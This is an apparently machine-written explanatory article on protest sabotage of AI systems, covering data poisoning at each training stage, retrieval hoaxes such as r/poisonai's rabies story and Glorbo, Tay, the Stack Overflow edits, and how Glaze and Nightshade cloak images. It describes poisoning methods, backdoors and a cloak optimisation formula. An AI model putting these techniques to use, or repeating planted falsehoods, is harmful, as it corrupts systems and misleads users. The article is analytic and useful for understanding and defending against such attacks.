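# Protest-motivated sabotage of AI systems by people who oppose AI

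## What protest sabotage of AI is and where it can enter a system

Protest sabotage of AI is the deliberate corruption of an AI system or its data by people who object to AI or to how companies build it. The usual method is data poisoning, which means placing altered or false material where a model will learn from it, so that the model behaves wrongly. Chatbots and image generators are vulnerable because their developers gather most of the training material from public web pages, which strangers write. Some opponents also plant hoaxes for AI search tools to repeat, or send chatbots abusive messages and dishonest ratings.

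The idea predates today's chatbots. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) argued that the public has power over technology companies because their products depend on data the public supplies. One of its examples is a listener who dislikes pop music and leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room so that a recommender system will suggest pop to people with similar tastes. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad material.

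It is harder to say how much of this goes on. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI, including boycotts and software that detects AI-written essays. Only 151 of them (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. However, the researchers put most posts about Nightshade, a tool that poisons image generators, under image cloaking, which means making small pixel changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model when it trains on the image. They recorded 465 mentions of Nightshade in that category. If Nightshade counts as data poisoning, the 4.6% figure is much too low, and adding those mentions could bring it to nearly 19%.

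### Borderline cases

An act counts as protest sabotage if it corrupts what an AI system learns or outputs and the person behind it objects to AI or to how companies build it. The act need not succeed, and the person need not want to destroy anything. Nightshade, for example, is a tool that teaches models false associations. Boing Boing (2024) quotes its makers as saying that their goal is "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for a licence looks attractive. An artist who uses Nightshade for that reason is still committing protest sabotage, because the tool corrupts what a model learns and the artist objects to unlicensed training.

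Cloaking images only to protect an artist's style is a closer call. Glaze, an earlier cloak from the same University of Chicago team, is meant to stop a model from learning how a particular artist draws. A model that trains on the cloaked pictures learns the wrong style, which is a kind of corruption. But the error is confined to that artist's style and mostly affects people who wanted to copy it, while requests for other things, such as a picture of a dog, still work. Purely defensive cloaking of this sort therefore falls just outside the definition of sabotage. The boundary depends on the artist's purpose, though, which can't be determined from the image, and the techniques are similar enough that evidence about one kind of cloak is often relevant to the other.

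A troll who has no view on AI and teaches a chatbot slurs for fun is not protesting. The damage may still be identical to a protester's, so trolling is decent evidence of what protest sabotage could do to a system, though not of how common it is.

Blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, is outside the definition because it corrupts nothing, even if the site owner strongly opposes AI. Vincent and colleagues call this a "data strike" and distinguish it from poisoning. Zhang and colleagues report that more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles and protects traffic for websites, had opted to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Physical damage is also outside the definition. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports one example, in which about ten people smashed windows at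 Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on 15 September 2026.

People who oppose AI have different objections. Artists object mainly over consent and copyright. A writer for The Markup (2023) found personal images in a training set whose builders had neither asked nor paid, and Nightshade's makers complain that developers can ignore opt-out lists without penalty. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) also objects to the loss of privacy and the exploitation of data generally, and advises, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them." Other people fear for their jobs or are angry at "slop", the common name for low-quality AI content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of online posts about slop, found that posters worried it would put people out of work, crowd out genuine creators and degrade information. Fear of advanced AI is the stated reason for Poison Fountain, a service that generates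 poisoned text and code. Futurism reports that its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species. Others mock AI, with insults such as "clanker" for an AI system, and this becomes trolling when they have no underlying objection.

### The route of one web page

Researchers often sort poisoning by the stage of a model's life when it happens, as *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) does for language models. Who can interfere, and how hard the damage is to repair, depends largely on the stage. Suppose a hobbyist with a page about bicycle repair resents AI companies for copying it, and so has put false statements in the text and cloaked the photographs.

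**Crawling.** A crawler first collects the page by following links and storing what it finds. Any site owner can interfere here without anyone's permission. The owner could alter the page or run a crawler tarpit, software that answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. The waste stops once the crawler's operator limits how much it takes from the site or avoids the site. Stored copies of bad pages can last much longer, particularly in a public archive that many developers use, but they are easy to delete if someone knows which ones are bad.

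**Curation.** Before training, developers run raw crawls through a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that turns crawled pages into training data. In the typical pipeline that Zhang and colleagues describe, software extracts the main text, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Outsiders can change the pages that enter the pipeline but not the filters. The pipeline is vulnerable because it relies on the assumption that a page with good form has sound content, so a false sentence about brake cables, written in tidy English, looks much like a true one. Vincent and colleagues observe that if a company detects and deletes a poisoned page, the poisoning "reduces to a data strike", meaning that the company loses only that page.

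**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, on text, code or images gathered mostly from the web. A language model predicts what comes next in the text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after its mistakes. Anyone whose web page survived curation has reached this stage. The damage can last as long as the model stays in use, and it can spread to products that other firms build on that model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which control of 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant behaviours that survived the later stages of training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a large model may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would be 11 billion, far more than one hobbyist's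 website could supply. This obstacle applies only if success depends on the share of data poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents.

Damage is most expensive to repair here. Deleting the bicycle page from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. To fix the model thoroughly, developers have to find the bad material, remove it and train again, either from the beginning or from a version saved before the model saw the page. Finding the material may be harder than removing it and retraining. The Week's *Nightshade* quotes Mashable's point that a developer would have to identify and remove each poisoned image individually. Developers can also try to train the bad behaviour out of the existing model, which is cheaper but less certain to work.

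**Fine-tuning.** Developers then train the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The bicycle page enters this set only if somebody picks it, for instance someone collecting one photographer's work to imitate it. People who write or label examples for the developer have better access, as do customers who can adjust a model through a fine-tuning service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) covers both routes, and its test of one attack used a set of 440 examples, 20 of them poisoned. In a set that small, a single contributor can affect how the model behaves. The effects last as long as anyone uses the fine-tuned version, but the developer can discard that version, clean the data and start again from the original model, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining.

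**Preference feedback.** Many companies collect ratings of answers, or choices between answers, and use them to train a model towards the behaviour people prefer. If a company trains on its users' ratings, any user can try to influence the model through them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user could persistently change what a model knows and how it behaves, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. A later version of the paper emphasises that the change affects the whole system and that the user needs no privileged access. The paper demonstrates a vulnerability but does not report users exploiting it in protest. To reverse such a change, the company would have to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain without the suspect ratings, so it needs records of which ratings it used.

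**Retrieval.** A false page, like the bicycle page, can also affect an AI system's answers after training. In retrieval, the system looks up web pages at the moment of answering, which changes the answer but not the model. Anyone who can publish a page that the system's search finds can influence its answers this way. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page full of lies about a hot-dog-eating contest and saw leading chatbots repeat them in less than 24 hours. The journalist was running a test, not protesting. Despite the title of Schneier's piece, the likely cause is retrieval, since a day is too short for several companies to have collected the page, retrained their models and released them. The damage lasts only while the page is online and the search keeps selecting it, so removing the page from the search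 results is enough to end it.

**Live conversation.** Any user can type abuse or falsehoods into a chatbot. This usually affects nobody else, because a conversation does not alter the underlying model, and opening a new chat clears it. The effects can persist or spread if the system carries memories between conversations or learns from the public as it runs, or if the company saves conversations as training material. Systems that learn from or respond to the public are vulnerable to brigading, in which many users act together to overwhelm them. This happened in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter. The usual remedy is to take the system offline and restore an earlier state.

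Opponents seem to concentrate on the beginning of this route. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, Zhang and colleagues found that 936 of 1,678 actions (55.8%) targeted crawling or the training data, 564 of them through image cloaking. This makes sense because a site owner or artist can act there alone, and damage to pretraining is the hardest to repair. But the count comes from a search for known tools and named actions. The researchers' own check found that the search missed most actions that involve no named tool, which would include dishonest ratings and abuse in a chat window.

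### Integrity, availability and the breadth of the damage

Security researchers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system produce wrong outputs, from attacks on availability, which use up resources so that the system or its builders can do less. Zhang and colleagues class poisoning services as attacks on integrity and crawler tarpits as attacks on availability. The two can overlap, since a crawler stuck in a tarpit overnight may also collect thousands of pages of gibberish.

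Sources may agree on the facts of an attack but classify it differently. One may call a poisoned web page an integrity attack, while another calls it an availability attack. NIST defines an availability attack by whether other people lose timely and reliable access to the system. It includes poisoning that degrades a whole model, because such damage effectively prevents the model's use, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) does the same. It is clearer to classify attacks by their immediate effect, treating wrong outputs as an integrity problem and wasted resources as an availability problem.

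Poisoning also varies in how much of a model's behaviour it is meant to change. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about ruining AI. It generally takes a lot of material and is likely to be detected. NIST notes that the simplest version, giving training examples false labels, may require mislabelling a large percentage of the examples, and that developers can usually detect the result because the model's ordinary performance scores fall. Those observations come from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and may not fully apply to chatbots.

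A narrower attack poisons a single concept. Scientific American describes how Nightshade can lead an image generator to treat a hat as a cake. The rest of the model can keep working normally, so the damage is harder to see in overall scores. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is narrower still, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment that NIST describes, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the wrong label, and afterwards misread any picture that contained the patch. Because someone has to supply the trigger after training, a backdoor suits an attacker who wants control at a particular moment. It is much less useful to a protester who wants the public to notice a worse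 product, unless ordinary users type the trigger anyway. Much of the laboratory research on poisoning nonetheless concerns backdoors, and the amount of poison needed to plant one may be far too little to make a model worse in general.

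## Public incidents and reports from workplaces

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Tay imitated the casual speech of a young American, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Within hours it was posting racist messages. It also posted messages denying the Holocaust, according to BBC's *Tay*. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours.

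In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blames some users for a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was.

This makes it hard to separate what Tay learned from what it merely repeated. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) explains that some users asked the bot to repeat what they had written, and it did. Those posts aren't evidence of learning, because the users supplied the words and the bot may have been no different afterwards. According to eWeek, the bot first parroted users and later generated inflammatory remarks of its own. If users' earlier messages caused those later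 remarks, then users had poisoned the system. But a chatbot can also produce offensive remarks because of a leading question or material that was in it from the start. Tay is therefore strong evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot embarrass its owner within a day, but weaker evidence that they can teach it anything.

Tay's speed made things worse because it posted far more tweets than staff could have read in advance. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says Tay posted more than 96,000 before its suspension, which is over one per second for a whole day. Microsoft suspended the account and deleted tweets. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000, though that number is suspiciously close to the bot's entire output.

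Most of the people who attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay were probably trolls. They made it post racism rather than complaints about AI, and Microsoft's statements don't mention any grievance. Harvard's case note *Tay* suggests that Microsoft made abuse more likely by presenting the bot as entertainment, which people can interpret however they like. The note contrasts Tay with Weathernews, a weather company whose crowd of contributors had a common purpose, and speculates that a bot presented as a way to advance AI research would have attracted fewer people but better behaviour. That might work on trolls, but it would be a poor defence against protesters, many of whom object to advancing AI.

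### The Glorbo hoax

The people behind Glorbo did have a grievance. In July 2023, players of the online game World of Warcraft noticed that Z League, a gaming website, was publishing what looked like machine-written summaries of threads from r/wow, the game's Reddit forum. On 20 July, one player posted a screenshot of several such articles to complain about them. Z League published an article based on the complaint later that day, according to Know Your Meme.

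Another Reddit user, kaefer_kriegerin, wrote an excited post about Glorbo, a new feature of the game that did not exist. According to PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators*, the user wanted to teach the bots a lesson about publishing without checking. Other players joined in and praised Glorbo in the comments. Z League published an article the same day about how excited players were. In the original post, kaefer_kriegerin had openly wished for "some major bot operated news websites to publish an article about this". The Z League article quoted that sentence as an example of players' enthusiasm, according to Platformer's *What should newsrooms do with AI?*

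Z League first added the word "Satire" to the headline and adjusted the description. It later removed the article, but SlashGear's *AI Just Got Pranked Into A Mistake No Human Would've Fallen For* reports that the site soon published another story, which paraphrased the comments in the Glorbo thread. Schneier (2023) noted in *Fooling an AI Article Writer* that the site's named authors were all fake and that the site seemed to run with almost no oversight. Players of another game, Destiny 2, copied the trick. Know Your Meme's *Glorbo AI Bait* names two more websites, Techbriefly and Gaming Acharya, that published articles about Glorbo.

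This was protest sabotage on a small scale. The players objected to how an AI system took their writing, so they corrupted its output, though as far as anyone knows they didn't corrupt the model itself. The false thread was source material for an article, like a web page that a model retrieves to answer a question, and the same software could have written an accurate article about a real thread a minute later.

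The comments probably helped the prank succeed, because software that summarises forum threads has little other information to use. *Redditors prank AI-powered news mill with "Glorbo" in World of Warcraft* (Crighton, 2024) compares the thread to improvised theatre, in which each participant accepts what the last one said and adds to it, and observes that people can create source materials that support the existence of an imaginary thing.

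### The Stack Overflow protest

In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, tried to spoil their own past posts just after the site agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The site's chief executive, quoted in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, said the collection had more than 59 million questions and answers. Volunteers had written them, and TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that some felt the deal exploited their data without their consent.

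Some Stack Overflow users deleted answers or tried to, and others replaced answers with protest messages. One user quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* had altered their highest-rated answers, presumably because those were the most valuable. Moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that moderators justified such reversals by saying that posts belong to a collective work and that users may delete them only in exceptional cases. Stack Overflow also complained of significant disruption to the site, according to Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*.

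Only part of this was sabotage. Deleting an answer withholds data, so it is closer to a data strike. Replacing a correct answer with a slogan corrupts the data, but a slogan is easy to recognise and wouldn't teach a model to write bad code. A plausible but wrong answer would do more harm to a model and to any programmer who relied on it, but the press accounts describe protest messages, not wrong answers.

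The protest almost certainly had no effect on OpenAI's models. OpenAI was to receive the answers through Stack Overflow, so once a moderator had restored an answer, the protester's edit would not be passed on. Edits also can't change copies made earlier, and Stack Overflow's pages had been public for years. The protesters had less control than the hobbyist with a bicycle website, who decides what the site serves. They had written the answers, but Stack Overflow ran the database, kept the old versions and had a commercial reason to restore them.

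### r/poisonai and the rabies hoax

The clearest recent case of protest sabotage comes from r/poisonai, a Reddit community that began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by late June. Its members post absurd claims as fact, hoping AI systems will repeat them. The community calls itself a source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information". Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* gives typical headlines, including one about American regulators ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup.

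A favourite hoax was that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the hoax, describes fake mourning posts, forged screenshots and commenters who pretended to discuss a real tragedy. The story then grew to include the claim that Vance had bitten President Donald Trump.

By 25 June 2026, an answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vance had died shortly before. The answer came from Search Assist, a feature that writes a short answer above the ordinary search results. It cited two pages, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) identifies as a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

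WKNA49 looked like a local news broadcaster. Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that also appears to run largely on AI and that based its story on the subreddit's posts. The site seems to have done much to make the hoax believable. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, quotes one of the original posts, which gives Vance's age as 205 and says that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, recommended the bite because it would confer powers "like spider-man", citing an article that Kennedy had written in red crayon at the age of 14. The WKNA49 version, which Tom's Guide quotes, leaves out the crayon and reads like a news report. In it, "sources familiar with the situation" suggest that Kennedy expected "biological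 benefits", on the basis of literature he had produced in his youth.

Tom's Guide says that DuckDuckGo's answer drew on Reddit, but the two pages that the answer cited were the WKNA49 article and the ABC report. The protesters' Reddit posts alone may not have been enough to mislead Search Assist, which may have repeated the joke only because another automated system had already turned it into news.

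The wording of the query probably contributed to the false answer too. The screenshot that circulated showed the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he had. Few reliable pages discuss Trump dying of rabies, so a search for those words will tend to return pages by the people who made it up. Gray writes that the false answer appeared when users asked whether the president was dead, which would make the error more serious because that is a more ordinary question. It's unclear how many people saw the answer without looking for it.

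Antipov reports that Brave's AI search also repeated the claim about Vance. Brave's representative responded that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It had fixed the answer by 27 June and planned further updates. The story dated Trump's death to 7 June, so the false answer probably lasted less than three weeks and may have lasted only a few days.

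### Retrieval or training

Some reports suggest that the hoax got into a model's training. Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. (Gray also calls the subreddit "r/poison", but the founding date, size and hoax all match r/poisonai.) OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an entry with AI-generated text in a public AI incident monitor, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which.

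The evidence strongly suggests that the rabies answer came from retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo's help page, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, generates an answer from it and links to one or two sources. The rabies answer had the same form. It also appeared at most 18 days after Trump's supposed death, which was probably too soon for a newly trained model to be the cause.

DuckDuckGo also relies on models built by other companies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists several used in its AI search and chat, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so the hoax could not have been in their original training data. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer within days, which would be surprising if the fault were inside another company's model.

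Ferdinand, who runs a security operations centre, reaches the same conclusion in *When the Internet Lies to AI*. He finds no evidence that the hoax changed any model's parameters, and prefers the terms "source poisoning" and "retrieval poisoning". He also objects to the word "hallucination", which Tom's Guide uses, because a hallucination is something a model invents without support, whereas here the model relied on a faked page. The central claim came from the hoax, although the ABC citation was arguably an ordinary mistake, since that report had nothing to do with Trump.

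DuckDuckGo could end the problem by changing what the search found or how Search Assist used it, without retraining a model. Retrieval is easier both to attack and to repair because changes don't have to pass through months of filtering and training first. Antipov adds that search engines have to answer questions about recent events quickly, and that fresh information often comes from places where anybody can post a convincing lie.

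In principle, a hoax can use the same route for years if nobody corrects it. Wilkowski (2026), in the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, mentions an invented cat that, according to Google's AI search summaries as late as February, wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks amount to resistance, and argues that an effective attack would have to be universal, so that AI stopped being useful for at least some critical purposes. The rabies hoax fell far short of that. It produced a ridiculous answer to a question that almost nobody would ask in earnest, and most DuckDuckGo users would have noticed nothing. It was much more successful as a demonstration, because newspapers and websites in several countries used it to explain that AI search can't be trusted.

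Most members may have wanted that anyway. Dellinger calls the campaign a coordinated attack by anti-AI activists, Jezebel calls the participants pranksters, and Antipov and Ferdinand call it an experiment. A community of 45,000 people surely includes activists, pranksters and experimenters. Peptide sellers use Reddit in much the same way to get their products into chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, so the technique alone doesn't reveal a motive.

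Reddit has not shut down r/poisonai, which had about 46,000 followers in August. That month, a Reddit spokesperson told Gray that the company was using AI to detect "subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. Those efforts seem to target spam and bots, so they could easily miss the members of r/poisonai, who are mostly human and hardly conceal what they are doing.

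### Counter-tools in Chinese workplaces

Workers have a more personal reason to sabotage an AI system when their employer wants to build it from their own knowledge. In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old who works on AI in Shanghai, published colleague.skill, a project that turns a worker's messages and documents from office software into an AI agent that can write reports and review code as that worker would. Zhou built it in under four hours, according to the South China Morning Post, and described it as a remedy for the colleague who quits and leaves "a mountain of unmaintained docs". Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that nearly 15,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that Zhou was uncomfortable when users began treating it as a way to replace their colleagues.

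ForkLog describes reports that, when the project appeared, employers were making staff document how they worked and made decisions, and then dismissing them. Managers described this as process optimisation, while workers called it "distillation". Workers had some reason to fear being replaced. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked whether AI could soon take over coding jobs. Two weeks later, the programmer and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

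Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, released a counter-tool called anti-distillation.skill. It is for employees whose managers tell them to hand over material for AI training. According to Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working*, the tool replaces the important insights in a document with "correct but useless nonsense". The company gets the rewritten version and the employee keeps a private copy of the original. Deng said that she did not oppose AI but wanted to resist its malicious use. The tool still fits the definition of protest sabotage, because she objects to how employers build these AI systems and it corrupts the material they use to build them.

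Members of r/poisonai add falsehoods, whereas a user of Deng's tool removes the valuable information from a document without adding anything false, so an employer who checks it for errors may not find any. The damage is also hard to repair, because deleting the bad document doesn't restore the good one, which only the employee has. But a manager who knows the job well might notice that the document doesn't explain anything and could ask for it again.

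"Training" may also not be the right word for what these employers do. A "skill" for an AI agent is normally a package of instructions and reference material that an existing model reads while it works. If colleague.skill works this way, a document stripped of useful detail affects the agent only while it is in the package, and the underlying model never changes. The result for the employer is similar either way, because the agent lacks the information it needs to do the job.

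Global Neighbours reports more than 4 million views within four days, which shows that the idea was popular but not how many people have used the tool on their employers. Giving a manager a doctored document is much riskier than viewing a tool. The press accounts of the tool don't describe a company whose AI agent failed because of it, but workers who did this successfully would have good reason to keep quiet.

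### Surveys of employees

People may admit to sabotage in an anonymous survey even if they would never tell a reporter. The most widely quoted survey figures come from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and Workplace Intelligence, a research firm. Their 2026 survey covered 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 other employees in the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe. Fortune (2026) reports that 29% of the non-executive employees, or about 350 people, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of those in Generation Z, the youngest group of workers.

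Most of what respondents admitted to is probably not sabotage in the ordinary sense. The survey counts putting confidential company information into public AI tools and using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved. Both may break company rules, and the first may cause serious harm, but a person who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot is usually trying to get work done with AI. The survey also counts refusing to use AI, which may well be a protest but doesn't corrupt anything.

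Writer's previous survey, of 1,600 executives and employees, gives a better idea of the proportions. It found that 31% of employees had engaged in sabotage, under a similarly broad definition that also included failing to report security breaches. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that only about one in ten said they had gone further, by doing worse work on purpose, manipulating performance measures or rejecting AI altogether. Because this smaller group includes people who merely refused to use AI, the share who tried to make an AI system or its data worse must be below a tenth, and it could be far below.

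TechRepublic reported the same 31% as the share of employees who refuse to use AI tools or their outputs, which makes it look as though nearly a third were boycotting AI. IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI* also listed tampering with the tools' performance and using unapproved ones. TechRepublic's article adds that 35% were paying for their preferred AI tools themselves, which suggests that much of the "sabotage" came from people who wanted more or better AI.

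According to HR Grapevine's *Gen Z 'sabotage'* (2026), the later survey covered people who use AI at work. It therefore left out the strongest opponents, who avoid AI entirely, and workers whose employers have no AI to sabotage. The first omission lowers the figure and the second raises it, so the figure can't be applied to workers in general.

Writer, which sells AI agents, also has a commercial interest in the subject. It benefits if executives believe that their current AI rollout is in trouble and that they need help. Another finding from the survey, reported by HR Grapevine, fits this message: 79% of executives acknowledge such difficulties. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified the results, but the surveyors chose to put unapproved software and deliberate tampering under one alarming word, and that choice produced the headline. A useful survey would ask separately whether people had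 ever given an AI system false data or dishonest ratings, and why.

### How often attempts fail

Cases like Tay and the rabies hoax show that members of the public can corrupt an AI system's output without special access, sometimes in less than a day. They are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Even the rabies hoax, r/poisonai's most famous, failed some of the time. Members complained, in character, that various AI models said Vance was alive and labeled the story of his death from rabies as satire. The community had also been posting other falsehoods since January, and coverage of the rabies hoax does not report that any AI system accepted the claim about soy lattes.

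The amount of coverage is also a poor guide. Dellinger, Jezebel and Tom's Guide all credit Futurism for the DuckDuckGo story, so a dozen articles may come from one journalist's discovery. Ferdinand similarly points out that in AI search, ten pages repeating a lie are not ten independent sources.

Reports are also biased towards sabotage that is easy to confirm. A journalist can confirm a false search answer from a link, or a racist tweet from a screenshot, in minutes. If poisoned web pages made a model slightly worse at programming, its users would see only ordinary bugs, and even the developer might not be able to trace them to a protest. The lack of confirmed cases of protesters damaging a model in pretraining is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence that they haven't managed it. Researchers can better estimate how often poisoning works by poisoning their own models, because they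 know exactly what data they added and can count the attempts that had no effect.

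## How Glaze and Nightshade work and what their makers' tests found

The best-known experiments of this kind come from the University of Chicago team that built Glaze and Nightshade, led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. Both tools are image cloaks that artists can download for free. Glaze was released in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. For each tool's paper, the team trained image generators on cloaked pictures and measured how often the output went wrong. Glaze defends one artist's style and Nightshade attacks the generator itself, but they work in much the same way.

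### How an image generator links words to pictures

An image generator learns from images paired with captions, mostly taken from web pages. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified account of the training. A feature extractor, $\Phi$, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\Phi(x)$, called its features. These record the picture's contents, colours, layout and style more compactly than the pixels do. Another component, $G$, takes the caption $s$ and predicts the features of the matching image, $G(s)$. Training adjusts $G$ to bring $G(s)$ closer to $\Phi(x)$. After training on enough pictures of dogs with "dog" in the caption, $G$ predicts features typical of dogs when given that word. When a user asks for a dog, a decoder turns those features into pixels.

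The features work like coordinates on a map with a very large number of dimensions, which researchers call feature space. Pictures with similar features lie close together. But some pixel changes that a person would barely notice move a picture a long way in feature space. A cloak is a set of such changes, found by searching for the ones that move the picture furthest in a particular direction. Training uses the features, so the generator learns from the picture's false position.

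### How Glaze disguises a style

Glaze is meant to counter a kind of copying in which someone downloads an artist's work, often as few as 20 pieces, and fine-tunes an existing image generator on it. The generator then produces pictures in that artist's style when a prompt includes the artist's name. According to Shan and colleagues, this process takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

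The Chicago team had already built Fawkes, a cloak that protects photographs from face recognition, but it worked poorly against image generators. A face recogniser needs only the features that identify a person, whereas a generator's features must hold enough information to rebuild the whole picture. A small change to the pixels, spread across all those features, alters each one only slightly. Glaze is therefore designed to change only the features that carry style.

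Nobody has a mathematical definition of style, so the researchers use a workaround. They take the artist's picture and have an existing AI model redraw it in a different style, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh, while keeping the subject and layout. The original and the redrawn version now differ in little except style, and Glaze searches for a cloak that moves the first towards the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

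Here $x$ is the artist's picture and $\delta$ is the cloak, the small change Glaze makes to each pixel. $T$ is the other style, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the picture redrawn in that style, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two sets of features. $|\delta|$ measures how much the picture's appearance changes, using a standard formula that approximates human judgements of similarity, and $p$ is the most change Glaze allows. Glaze looks for the cloak that brings the picture's features as close as possible to those of the redrawn version without changing its appearance by more than $p$. The team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks the same to people but has the features of an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

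A cloak can work even if it moves the picture only part of the way towards another style. A generator's output varies continuously, so a partial shift produces a blend of the two styles. This is often enough to spoil the copy, because an imitation with the wrong brushwork is of little use to the person who wanted it. With a face recogniser, which picks from a fixed set of answers, a cloak that falls slightly short of changing the answer achieves nothing.

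### What artists thought of the results

The researchers tested Glaze by trying to copy artists' styles. Four working artists each gave them between 26 and 34 private pieces, none of which appeared in public training sets. The team also used 30 works from each of 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned two image generators on cloaked and uncloaked versions of these pictures, then asked for new pictures in each artist's style.

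They then surveyed 1,156 people from the artist community, 151 of whom also took part in a longer follow-up. Each participant compared four imitations with four originals by the same artist and rated how well Glaze had protected the style. The researchers calculated the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, to check whether the imitations still belonged to the artist's genre. They counted a genre shift when the original genre was not among CLIP's top three matches.

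| Generator and artists copied | Protection rated successful, without and with Glaze | Genre shift, without and with Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, working artists | 4.6% and 94.3% | 2.4% and 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% and 93.3% | 1.3% and 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% and 97.4% | 6.4% and 97.4% |
| Scenario.gg (a commercial copying service), working artists | 6.2% and 92.5% | 3.8% and 94.2% |

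These effects are large, and they are fairly credible because CLIP's results, which personal interest could not bias, broadly matched the artists' judgments. The participants had an interest in the outcome, since the team recruited them through artists' social and professional networks, and 97% of survey respondents expected AI to reduce some artists' job security. Even so, they rarely said that a style was protected when Glaze had not been applied to the pictures.

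DALL·E-mega was the exception. Artists called the protection successful in almost a third of cases where there was none, probably because DALL·E-mega was a weak generator whose imitations were poor anyway. A high rating therefore means that the copy was bad, not necessarily that the generator had learned the wrong style. This is a reasonable measure for an artist who wants to stop imitators, but it is less useful for judging how thoroughly a cloak corrupts a model.

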